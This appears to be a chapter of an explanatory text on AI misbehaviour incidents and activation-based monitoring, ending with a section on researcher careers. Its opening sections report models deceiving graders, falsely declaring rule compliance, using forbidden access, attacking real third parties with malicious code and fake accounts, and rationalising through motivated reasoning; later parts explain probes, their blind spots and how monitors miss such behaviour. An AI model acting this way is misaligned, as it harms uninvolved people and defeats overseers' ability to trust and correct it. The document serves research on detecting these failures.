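In one case, an early version of the model ran a database query that was too broad and accidentally saw an answer it was not supposed to use. It submitted the answer anyway and deliberately widened its stated margin of error so that the result would not look implausibly precise. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the system card, reports that features for rationalizing theft, avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active. The verbalizer's description referred to cheating "while maintaining plausible deniability".

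Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe another case from the training transcripts. Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros (shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code). It used one anyway and added a line to its program declaring that it had used none. The model didn't explain the line in its written output, but the NLA described it as a trick to mislead a grader.

Readers could tell that the declaration was false by comparing it with the program. The internals added evidence about why the line was there, and a reason to look at this transcript in the first place. The evidence about motive is weaker because it depends on a kind of claim that researchers can't check directly. The feature labels need the same caution as the deception features in Claude 3 Sonnet.

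*Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that Anthropic is fairly confident the model was trying to complete its tasks by forbidden means and had no hidden goal of its own. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* adds that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions. Anthropic describes the final version as greatly improved, though not completely free of reckless and deceptive behavior. Monitoring like this can't establish how much of that behavior remains, because it can miss misbehavior that none of the chosen features represents.

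### The incident at the UK AI Security Institute

In July 2026, UK AISI was testing how well several models could break into simulated computer networks. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. According to the institute's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems on July 28.

In 10 of 122 runs, models acted against real people or organizations unconnected to the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI counted, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

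In the worst case, Mythos 5 failed to solve its task by permitted means, then submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. When other people objected, it called the problem an honest mistake and tried again. The maintainer never accepted the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the behavior "a severe form of dishonesty".

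Some of the test instructions mistakenly barred the model from the network it needed for the intended solution. According to XenoSpectrum, Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden network anyway in 7 of its 10 runs with such an error. These errors may help explain why the model looked for other routes, but they don't explain the fake accounts.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that when AISI first disclosed the incident in August, it did not know at what point the model had realized its actions were real. The timing matters because a model that sincerely mistakes a person for part of an exercise needs better information, but one that attacks knowing the person is real needs different training.

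AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis on October 23. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the nine of 43 runs in which Mythos 5 exceeded its instructions and affected real people or organizations. AISI summarized its analysis in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) and gave the details in the technical report by Järviniemi and colleagues.

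### Replaying the attack

Järviniemi and colleagues tested what information would have made Mythos 5 stop. When a model's work grows too long for it to process at once, software replaces the earlier part with a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers made such a summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, then added statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, or that the model was on the real internet.

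The researchers let the model continue its task from each edited summary for up to 50 turns, with another AI system inventing realistic responses so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, from the same summaries, they asked the model directly whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the attack was allowed.

After about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. But it kept attacking, even with 16 statements, in every run the researchers observed. They then added a section that told it outright not to attack, and it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. (Developers would usually put such an instruction in the prompt, where a model might take it more seriously.)

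Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently attacked in situations where they answered that attacking would harm real people, and only Claude Opus 5.5 did not. The result depends partly on the question's wording. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

The researchers also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, the model inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. But human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file. The researchers compiled 15 types of invalid argument and found that Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they tested.

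They call this *motivated reasoning*, meaning that the conclusion the model needed in order to continue influenced how it read the evidence. Lack of ability doesn't explain these mistakes well, since less capable Claude models made fewer of them. All the invalid arguments also supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

That second observation has another possible explanation. Nearly everything in a cybersecurity exercise is simulated, so a model with a lot of experience of such exercises could lean toward "simulated" without any motive. But the longer Mythos 5 worked on the task, the more often it said the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this. That pattern fits motivated reasoning better.

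To see whether the incident was a freak event, the researchers built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges in which a model could attack an uninvolved third party:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
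| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra never tried to deliver malicious code, but their results aren't equivalent. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail, so it might go further if attacking were easier or if it were more capable. GPT-6 Astra's result is difficult to interpret because, in 89% of its runs, it correctly stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated.

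### What the replays can't settle

All the evidence for these findings comes from behavior, written reasoning and answers to questions, not from activations. This evidence shows that telling Mythos 5 the truth about its target did not reliably stop it, because the researchers changed the information and observed how the model behaved. Their explanation of why it continued is less certain. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that the chain of thought and the answers come from the model under investigation, and that it is unclear how to verify them.

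The gap between what Mythos 5 said and what it did has at least two explanations. It may have represented the maintainer as a real person throughout the attack and continued anyway, or it may never have considered the matter until someone asked. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the second possibility when discussing evaluation awareness, noting that a follow-up question lets a model combine clues it had not combined while working. In the replays, the models that attacked wrote about possible harm to real people in only 11 to 57% of runs, depending on the model.

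Activations from the attack could help distinguish between these explanations. If an NLA repeatedly described a real person at the tokens where Mythos 5 was writing that the maintainer was simulated, that would be evidence against a sincere mistake, though not proof, because the verbalizer could have inferred that the maintainer was real. Anthropic would normally have to do this research, since it has the weights.

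Anthropic used the transcripts to reconstruct what the model did. XenoSpectrum reports that the company considered the incident about as serious as an earlier one, in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library of programming tools. In the later incident, the model departed somewhat less from its task, because it had first tried the permitted methods.

The two organizations disagree about why newer Claude models did better. Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training may have contributed, according to XenoSpectrum, while AISI can't rule out that the models behaved well because they recognized a test. Mythos 5 considered the possibility of an alignment evaluation in only 2% of the simulated challenges, while newer Claude models did so much more often. Anthropic could suppress the models' internal representations of being tested, as it did with Sonnet 4.5, and see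 whether the attacks return, but that experiment would have the same weaknesses as the earlier one.

Motivated reasoning is a problem for monitors that read text. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that Anthropic's own monitor would probably have missed the earlier Mythos 5 incident, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified.

Anthropic had to search for such cases afterward. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests, which found three incidents but overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. This found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Transcripts are easy to search for internet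 addresses but hard to search for a false belief about who is at the other end. An NLA that writes 500 tokens about every activation would take too much computation to run on all 481 million transcripts.

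## Probes that detect misuse and reward hacking from activations

A tool that checks hundreds of millions of transcripts must use very little computation on each one. A probe turns an activation into one number, which estimates how likely the text is to have some property, such as asking for help with a weapon.

### A weighted sum and a threshold

The simplest probe is linear. For an activation x, it computes

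p = σ(w · x + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation, and w · x is the sum of each number times its weight. The constant b is added to that sum. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. For example, with an activation of (1.5, 0.5), weights of (2, −1) and b = −1, the total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and p is 0.82.

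Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe the usual way to find the weights. Researchers collect texts with known labels, record the model's activations at one layer, and fit w and b by logistic regression. The loss on each text is −ln p if it has the property and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. Working out the gradient gives a simple rule:

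change in w = η(y − p)x

where η is the learning rate and y is 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a harmless one. If the text in the example was harmful, y − p is 0.18, so training adds a little of x to the weights, and similar activations will score higher. If it was harmless, y − p is −0.82, and training makes a much larger correction in the other direction. The language model's own weights don't change.

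Developers usually have plenty of harmless examples and few harmful ones. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained spam probes on one to ten spam emails, paired with either an equal number of ordinary emails or 1,750. Using 1,750 raised the share of spam emails caught by about 9 percentage points for their five best probes, at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless messages. But it slightly lowered the share of spam caught among text messages, which the probes had not trained on.

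To turn the probability p into a decision, researchers choose a threshold by scoring labeled texts kept out of training. To limit false alarms to 1%, they could score 10,000 harmless texts and set the threshold so that only 100 of them exceed it. A lower threshold catches more harmful texts but also flags more harmless ones.

### When almost everything is harmless

When bad exchanges are rare, most of a probe's flags can be wrong even if its false alarm rate is only 1%. Suppose such a probe catches 90% of bad exchanges, and 1 exchange in 10,000 is bad. Out of a million exchanges, 100 are bad, and the probe flags 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is 9,999. Only 90 of the 10,089 flags are correct, or about 1 in 112.

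A company can't refuse 112 requests to stop one harmful request, so it uses the probe to select exchanges for a stronger, more expensive reviewer, usually another language model. If the reviewer also catches 90% of bad exchanges and flags 1% of harmless ones, and its errors are independent of the probe's, it flags 81 bad exchanges and about 100 harmless ones. Nearly half of its flags are correct, and it reads only 1% of the traffic. The improvement is smaller in practice because the reviewer may misjudge the same exchanges as the probe.

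The reviewer never receives the ten bad exchanges that the probe missed, so developers set the probe's threshold low and rely on the reviewer to dismiss the extra false alarms.

### Two probe systems for dangerous requests

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) and Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) both described systems like this in January 2026.

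| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Model studied | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Danger | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Cyberattacks |
| Layers the probe reads | All | One in the middle |
| Text it reads | The prompt, and the answer as the model writes it | The prompt only |
| Share passed to a language model | 5.5% of real traffic | Under 10% of test prompts |
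| Computing cost | About 1/40 of an earlier system in which a language model read everything | As little as 1/50 of using Gemini 2.5 Flash alone |

A probe takes so little computation because the model has already produced the activations in order to answer. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of the open-weight model Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Having a separate model with 4 billion parameters read the same token takes about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. (Only part of Anthropic's 40-fold saving comes from the probe. Compared with a two-stage system without one, the saving is about eightfold.)

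A probe that scores an answer as the model writes it is harder to train, because the labels apply to whole exchanges but the probe has to score every token. Suppose a harmful exchange and a harmless one begin with the same innocent paragraph. Ordinary training would push the probe toward p = 0.5 throughout that paragraph, since half of its labels are "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting each token's loss in proportion to e^z, where z is the probe's score before the logistic function. A token with a score of 4 then counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a score of −4, so the innocent paragraph has almost no effect on training. They also average the scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word can't raise an alarm.

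On about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get past Claude's safeguards, a probe set to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations let roughly 1.4% of attacks succeed. That was almost as good as a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, though the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions. Combining the two worked better than either alone, because their mistakes overlapped less than those of two language models did. In the final system, an exchange that the probe passes on gets the score

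0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score

Anthropic ran this system on real traffic throughout December 2025 without letting it affect users. It would have refused 0.05% of requests, or about 1 in 110 of those that the probe passed on. Some of these refusals were presumably correct, so the rate of mistaken refusals would have been lower. In a separate test, people attacked the system for an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious vulnerability, which worked on some but not all of the eight test questions.

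DeepMind's problem is harder in one respect, because a request to attack a computer network can closely resemble a request to defend one. Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold that minimizes a weighted average of the error rates on several sets of prompts. False alarms on ordinary prompts get the largest weight, 50, because attacks are rare. Missed attacks get a weight of 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions get 2. A lower threshold that caught another 5% of attacks but flagged another 1% of ordinary prompts would therefore be worse, since 5 × 5 is less than 50 × 1.

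Their probes also had to work on prompts of up to about a million tokens, although training on such long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. An ordinary linear probe, which averages over the whole prompt, did badly on them. The researchers' preferred design computes averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one, so it can learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. Here is how it compares with language models that read the prompt:

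| | Preferred probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Harmless short security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Short attack prompts missed | 8.6% | 8.6% | 16.0% |
| Weighted error on all test sets | 2.64% | 2.04% | 2.21% |

Another probe from Kramár and colleagues had a weighted error of 2.50%, higher than that of Flash or Pro, although they write that it outperformed all the language models. The probe's main advantage is that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Using the probe for clear cases and passing only those with scores between two thresholds to Flash gave a lower error than either method alone, though the uncertainty is large.

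These figures can't show which company has the better probe, because the dangers, test prompts and error measures all differ. Google has used the findings to deploy probes against cyber misuse in Gemini. In October 2026, OpenAI reported in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that activation probes are the first stage of its internal monitoring, before a model reviews cases.

### Goodfire's probes for reward hacking

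OpenAI's monitoring focuses on misbehavior by the model rather than by its users, as does Goodfire's study *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (September 17, 2026). The study opens with an incident from July, when hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data, while looking for a way to cheat on an evaluation.

The researchers tested three of the most capable open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common benchmarks for AI agents. They found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. In some runs, the model copied a memorized solution word for word, although it had been instructed to solve the problem itself. In others, it recognized that it was being evaluated and reasoned about the hidden tests. The rate depends on what counts as hacking, since a model can reason about what a hidden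 test will check and still try to solve the problem as instructed.

To find an internal signal of reward hacking, the researchers used simple artificial code examples and subtracted the average activation on honest examples from the average on hacking examples. They then searched ordinary internet text for passages that strongly activate the resulting direction. One passage describes manufacturers who design computers to be fast on speed tests but not in normal use. Another describes a system for turning aerial photographs into street maps that cheated by hiding information in the images for later use. Neither passage resembles a coding exercise, so the direction seems to represent something like gaming a measure of success, not just a stylistic habit in the artificial code.

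Goodfire reports that probes for this signal caught reward hacking that language models missed when reading the chain of thought, and that the probes generalized well beyond their training data. The company hopes to use the probes during training to pause runs in which a model is cheating and to find broken or impossible tasks that encourage cheating.

A probe's flags are more reliable when the behavior it detects is common. If half of all runs involve reward hacking, and a probe catches 90% of those runs while wrongly flagging 1% of the others, about 99% of its flags are correct. If hacking were as rare as the bad exchanges in the earlier example, more than 99% of the same probe's flags would be wrong.

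The title's claim that models "know" they are reward hacking is harder to establish. Reading about reward hacking can activate the direction, as happened with the internet passages, and the deception features in Claude 3 Sonnet have the same problem. A good test would use runs in which a model considers a shortcut and rejects it, because a probe that responds to the topic alone would flag those runs too.

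Training changes a model, so a probe fitted to one version may not work on the next. Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, prepared a monitor on an early version of a coding model without using any model-written examples of reward hacking. After reinforcement learning made the model hack more, the unchanged monitor still detected the hacking and located where it occurred. It tracks how activations change as the model moves from solving the problem to reasoning about an exploit and then carrying it out. By contrast, *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes a monitor that learns from a model fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking. A developer who waits for such examples can't have the monitor ready before the behavior appears.

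Qu also used the monitor's representation to steer the model and to guide its training, and both reduced hacking while preserving honest solutions. However, training a model to lower its monitor score is risky because the model can learn to represent hacking differently instead of hacking less. The monitor would then fail to detect hacking that continues.

### A concept or its usual wording

A probe trained to detect dangerous requests may learn how people tend to phrase them rather than what makes them dangerous. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found strong evidence of this in simple probes trained on public datasets. The probes were at least 98% accurate on new examples from the same datasets, but a classifier that only counted words and short phrases was more than 95% accurate on most of the datasets.

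The probes then failed on unfamiliar data. One for Llama 3.1 70B dropped from 99.4% accuracy to 0.4% on a different collection of harmful requests. (A probe that never flags anything would score 0% there.)

In another experiment, the researchers kept the form of each harmful request but made its content harmless, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A probe for Llama 3.1 8B flagged 79% of these harmless requests, but only 4% after they were rephrased. The probes also flagged 40 to 80% of innocent questions that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a running program.

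These results reflect the training data more than the general abilities of probes. The harmful examples came from one source and the harmless ones from another, so a probe could separate them by style without learning anything about harm. DeepMind's team tried to prevent this by training on harmless security questions that experts had chosen because they resembled attacks. The team's preferred probe still flags such questions about ten times as often as ordinary prompts, so the problem remains in a milder form. Gemini 2.5 Flash flags the security questions twice as often as the probe does, which suggests that having a model read the text doesn't solve the problem either.

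### Classifying without explaining

Even a probe that has learned the right concept doesn't explain the model's behavior. Bau Lab's *Tutorial* points out that the model may not use the information the probe finds.

When a more powerful probe detects a concept, the model may not represent that concept at all. *linear vs non linear probes for interpretability*, an online post, distinguishes between whether a model represents a concept and whether a probe can deduce it from the activations. Suppose a model stores two yes-or-no facts separately and never compares them. A linear probe can't tell whether the two answers match, because no weighted sum with a single threshold separates "yes, yes" and "no, no" from the other two combinations. A small neural network can detect a match by making the comparison itself.

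Improving a probe as a monitor can make its results weaker evidence about the model. For example, DeepMind's preferred probe first passes the activations through a small neural network. Weaker evidence about the model doesn't matter for catching attacks, so probes suit the pragmatic researchers better than those who want to reverse-engineer a whole model.

### When reading the text does as well

The evidence that a request is dangerous is usually in the text, so a language model can find it too. On DeepMind's test sets, Gemini Flash and Pro had lower overall error than the probe, and a company with few prompts to check could use one of them instead. Activations are more useful when the model represents something that the text leaves out.

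*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, compares the two approaches on AI agents. The researchers built a dataset of 163,016 conversations, half of which contain a statement that the model should recognize as false, usually because it contradicts something earlier in the conversation. They trained several kinds of probe on this dataset and tested them on agents that had an ordinary task and a secret second one, such as sabotage.

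After each action, the researchers added a question to the agent's context, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and supplied the answer themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No". The final score is the probe's score after "No" minus its score after "Yes". If the agent has been working on its secret task, "No" is a lie and "Yes" is honest, so the difference should be large. Subtracting also cancels anything in the conversation that raises both scores.

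The strongest probes scored an AUROC of 98.7% on one set of these tests, against 97.7% for the strongest language model that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad step scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It covers every possible threshold, but a monitor for rare events can use only the strict ones, where the probes' advantage was larger. With false alarms limited to 1% of harmless steps, the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the bad steps than the language model did.

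The researchers set each threshold in this comparison on the test data itself, so false alarms could be more common in use. Even with a false alarm rate of 1% per step, an honest agent that takes 100 steps has a 63% chance of triggering at least one alarm, if the alarms are independent. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms may be a problem in realistic use. The text monitors could not read the agents' reasoning, and the strongest commercial models did poorly because their providers blocked many of the requests. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how probes compare with a good monitor that reads the chain of thought, which is what Goodfire tested.

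In a different experiment, the researchers asked two models with different trained-in hidden goals about a goal that only one of them had. Both denied having it, so one was lying and the other was honest. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so no text monitor could have succeeded, but the probe still distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 99.5%.

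A simpler method did about as well as the probe. The researchers asked each model whether it had responded truthfully, and compared the probabilities it gave to "No" and "Yes" instead of reading its answer. Across eight models with hidden goals, the median AUROC was 91.3% for this method and 90.8% for the probe. Someone who can run the model and see its token probabilities may not need a probe to detect such lies.

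Both methods depend on what the model represents at that moment. One of the eight models recommended renting computers from a fictional company, Bird Labs, but only when its instructions identified the user as a business customer. The model denied this goal when business customers asked about it, and the probe caught 94% of those denials with a 2% false alarm rate. When users with free accounts asked, the probe caught only 2% of the denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model plays a different character for free users, and that this character, in a sense, believes it has no hidden goal. An auditor who tested only the free version would miss the hidden goal, even with an excellent probe.

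## How researchers move between universities, fellowships and companies

Google DeepMind's staff developed the probes for Gemini, a startup developed the probes for reward hacking, and a nonprofit ran the study of lying agents. Researchers move between organizations like these, and each move can change which models they can look inside and how freely they can publish. One common way into the field is a fellowship, a paid, fixed-term period of research.

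### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic's fellowship program supports people from outside the company while they do research under its staff. For the first cohort, in March 2025, Anthropic planned to take 10 to 15 people for six months, mainly mid-career technical professionals who wanted to move into AI safety. Fellows now stay for four months, and Anthropic has taken more than 200 since early 2025.

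Applicants for Anthropic's fellowship don't need a PhD, publications or experience in machine learning, but they must program fluently in Python. They go through reference checks, technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion. They also need the right to work in the US, the UK or Canada, because the company doesn't sponsor visas for fellows.

Anthropic raised its fellowship pay from $2,100 a week in 2025 to $3,850 a week, or roughly $67,000 over four months, for the cohorts starting in May and July 2026. The 2026 offer also included about $15,000 a month for computing.

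Fellows work closely with Anthropic's researchers, but Anthropic said at the launch that it would not officially employ them. In its posting for the October 2025 cohort, Anthropic said that a "third-party talent partner" would employ the fellows and that they would have access to health insurance and a retirement plan. The 2026 terms also resemble those of a job, with a 40-hour week and benefits that vary by country.

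Mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with the mentor. Fellows aim to produce something public, usually a paper. They mostly use open-weight models and the programming interfaces available to any paying customer. This restriction matters more in interpretability than in most other areas, because the customer interface to Claude doesn't provide the model's activations. A fellow who wants to study activations usually has to study another company's model.

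For example, Anthropic says Kola Ayonrinde led the project on the J++ lens, the improved version of the Jacobian lens, as part of the program and wrote it up with Jack Lindsey of the interpretability team. They released the code, the lenses and an interactive demo that runs on the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B. Outsiders can check these results, which they can't do with most of Anthropic's experiments on Claude.

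Fellows Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski built the public library for making attribution graphs, with Lindsey and his colleague Emmanuel Ameisen as mentors. In both projects, fellows adapted a method that Anthropic's staff had developed on Claude so that people without access to Claude's weights could use it.

Most Anthropic fellows don't work on interpretability. Some have studied cyberattacks, jailbreaks, and how one model can pass a preference for owls to another through lists of numbers. Fellows no longer necessarily do safety research. For the cohort starting in January 2027, USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists separate tracks for security, reinforcement learning, the performance of machine learning systems, and economics and policy.

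Over 35% of fellows from past cohorts have joined Anthropic full-time. If that share applies to all 200 fellows, more than 70 have joined, which makes the program an important recruiting channel for the company. Anthropic asks for applicants who would be interested in a permanent job there, which presumably raises the share. Over 65% of fellows have published work from their fellowship.

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic gave higher numbers, with over 40% of fellows in previous cohorts receiving a full-time offer and over 80% producing papers. Outcomes may not have worsened since then. Some people turn down offers, and a paper can come out months after a fellowship ends. The program has also grown, so a larger share of its fellows may have finished only recently.

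### MATS and its alumni

MATS, an educational nonprofit, runs a similar program that doesn't belong to any AI company. Its terms for the cohort starting in January 2027 appear next to Anthropic's most recent published ones:

| | Anthropic Fellows | MATS |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | 12 weeks, with a possible extension of 6 to 12 months |
| Pay | $3,850 a week | $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel |
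| Computing budget | About $15,000 a month | Up to $16,000 a month for technical projects |
| Visas | No sponsorship | Support for the J-1, a US visa for exchange visitors |
| Mentors | Anthropic staff | Researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Redwood Research and elsewhere |

MATS reports that more than 80% of fellows who apply for an extension get one, with pay of $7,680 a month, so a fellow can spend well over a year on research without joining a company. Each fellow has a research manager as well as a mentor.

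MATS applicants for experimental research first take standardized tests of coding and research judgment. Mentors then review applications to their own projects, and MATS makes offers by matching the mentors' rankings with the applicants'. Company researchers who serve as mentors therefore have a lot of influence over who enters the field, even through an independent program.

MATS has 631 alumni, and it reports that 75% of those who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security. About 10% have co-founded AI safety startups. A year earlier, MATS reported that 80% of those who had finished before 2025 worked in AI safety or security, including more than 200 at employers including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, the policy research organization RAND and several nonprofits. The list doesn't show how many alumni went to companies or how many work on interpretability.

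According to Richards, 72 people answered an older survey in 2024, or 46% of the alumni of the first four programs. Of the respondents, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment or control (preventing harm from models that may not be aligned), and another 29% did alignment research independently, for a total of 78%, or 56 people. About 85 alumni didn't answer. The true share would be 36% if none of them had stayed in the field and 90% if all of them had.

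The categories are also not clear-cut. MATS lists three alumni who classified their work as "capabilities", meaning work that makes AI more powerful. One described their job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", and another was working on startups intended to improve AI safety.

### Leave, joint posts and fixed terms

Some researchers work at a company without giving up their university careers. A professor on leave keeps the university post and is expected to return to it, while someone with a joint post divides their time between two employers. Goodfire says its team includes "professors on leave". Professors who work at a company get computing power and colleagues that few universities can offer, but their students may lose a supervisor while they are away. With a joint post, it may be unclear which employer decides whether a result can be published.

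People can also collaborate without changing jobs, as researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto did in the 2023 study of influence functions.

Internships are short and usually come before a researcher has settled into a career. Fellowships can fill the same role, and they don't always lead people away from universities. One respondent to the MATS survey had returned to a PhD at Imperial College London and was trying to turn an idea from the program into a thesis project. Another had become a postdoctoral researcher on an unrelated topic and thought about alignment in their spare time.

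Experienced researchers sometimes agree to a fixed term too. In March 2025, Nicholas Carlini announced that he was leaving Google DeepMind after seven years to join Anthropic "for a year" (Carlini, 2025, *Career Update*). He works on adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on AI systems, rather than interpretability. By early 2026, Anthropic had listed him as a possible mentor for fellows starting that May and July, so he apparently expected to stay longer.

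MATS has a longer program called a residency. According to MATS's *How it works*, residents do individual research in blocks, and at the end of each block a panel reviews the evidence they have produced. Some then get help finding an employer. The residency resembles a research grant with regular checks and suits people whose projects no company has a reason to pay for.

### Moves that researchers have made public

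Arthur Conmy has worked on interpretability at several kinds of organization. He lists an internship at Meta in 2021, while he was studying mathematics at Cambridge, followed by the nonprofit Redwood Research, MATS, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team from 2023. As of June 2026, he described his current work as post-training to better align Gemini, and interpretability as past work. He made this change without leaving Google DeepMind, so a count of people changing employers would not include it.

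Nick Cammarata, who argues that neurons are easier to read than most researchers think, went from OpenAI to Goodfire. In August 2024 he was only a supporter of the startup. *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024) quoted him as a researcher "formerly at OpenAI" who thought Goodfire had the best team to bring interpretability into practical use. By May 2025 he was an author of the company's research, as Goodfire's *Announcing our $50M Series A* shows. He would return to OpenAI if its talks with Goodfire led to an acquisition.

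Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, came from DeepMind, where he had founded the mechanistic interpretability team. Marius Hobbhahn joined MATS in the winter of 2022–23 under Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. He published several posts on interpretability and then helped start Apollo Research, the nonprofit that later tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for deception. MATS quotes him as saying that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without the program, because it let the founders get to know one another before they committed to anything.

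Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 and announced that he would join METR, an independent organization that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems. Joe Carlsmith moved from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. Neither describes his work at Anthropic as interpretability.

Cammarata and McGrath both moved to Goodfire, but two moves don't show that more interpretability researchers leave large companies than join them. To find that out, someone would have to track everyone in the field, including the people who stayed where they were. People who publish essays about changing jobs also tend to have strong views about their old or new employer, so their reasons may not be typical.

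The programs' own figures cover more people but don't measure what difference the programs made. If, for example, 70 fellows joined Anthropic and the company would have hired 60 of them anyway, the fellowship would have changed where only ten of them work. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would give a better estimate, but it would not show whether universities lost people they would otherwise have kept.

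### Arguments for and against working at a company

Benton and Carlsmith both think AI could lead to human extinction, and both want some way to limit the speed of its development. Carlsmith (2025) explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* why he nevertheless joined a company that builds AI. Benton (2026) explains why he left the same company in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*.

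One reason researchers join AI companies is access to the people and models there. Carlsmith had written about alignment for years from outside these companies, and he wanted to work with the people most likely to carry out his plans so he could find out what the plans had missed. Interpretability researchers have an even more concrete reason, since outsiders don't have the activations or training data of Claude Opus 4.6, and both were needed to explain why it replied in Russian.

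Company staff can also get their methods into products. Arthur Conmy was one of the core engineers who first added probes to Gemini's deployments, according to his MATS page. A university researcher's better probe would reach Gemini only if someone at Google decided to use it. Carlsmith adds that companies are well placed to share credible evidence of danger and support regulation, so employees may be able to help slow AI development as well as make it safer.

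Benton is less hopeful about this kind of influence. He writes that competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. He says many safety researchers feel that less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, and that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. His account carries weight because he has seen this from the inside. But he doesn't describe a case in which Anthropic overruled its safety researchers, so it is hard to judge how much influence they have.

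A more basic objection is that nobody should work for an organization that makes the world more dangerous. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He also thinks one person's work can be worthwhile even if the organization does harm. That second argument can apply to a safety researcher at any company, but it depends on what the work does. A better probe for detecting attacks helps prevent misuse, but it may also make a company more comfortable releasing a powerful model sooner.

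Carlsmith was worried enough about confidentiality to settle the terms in advance. Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his work there. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also keeps the communications staff informally up to date. He still expects some friction, including from social pressure, and says a serious loss of public writing would be a strong reason to leave.

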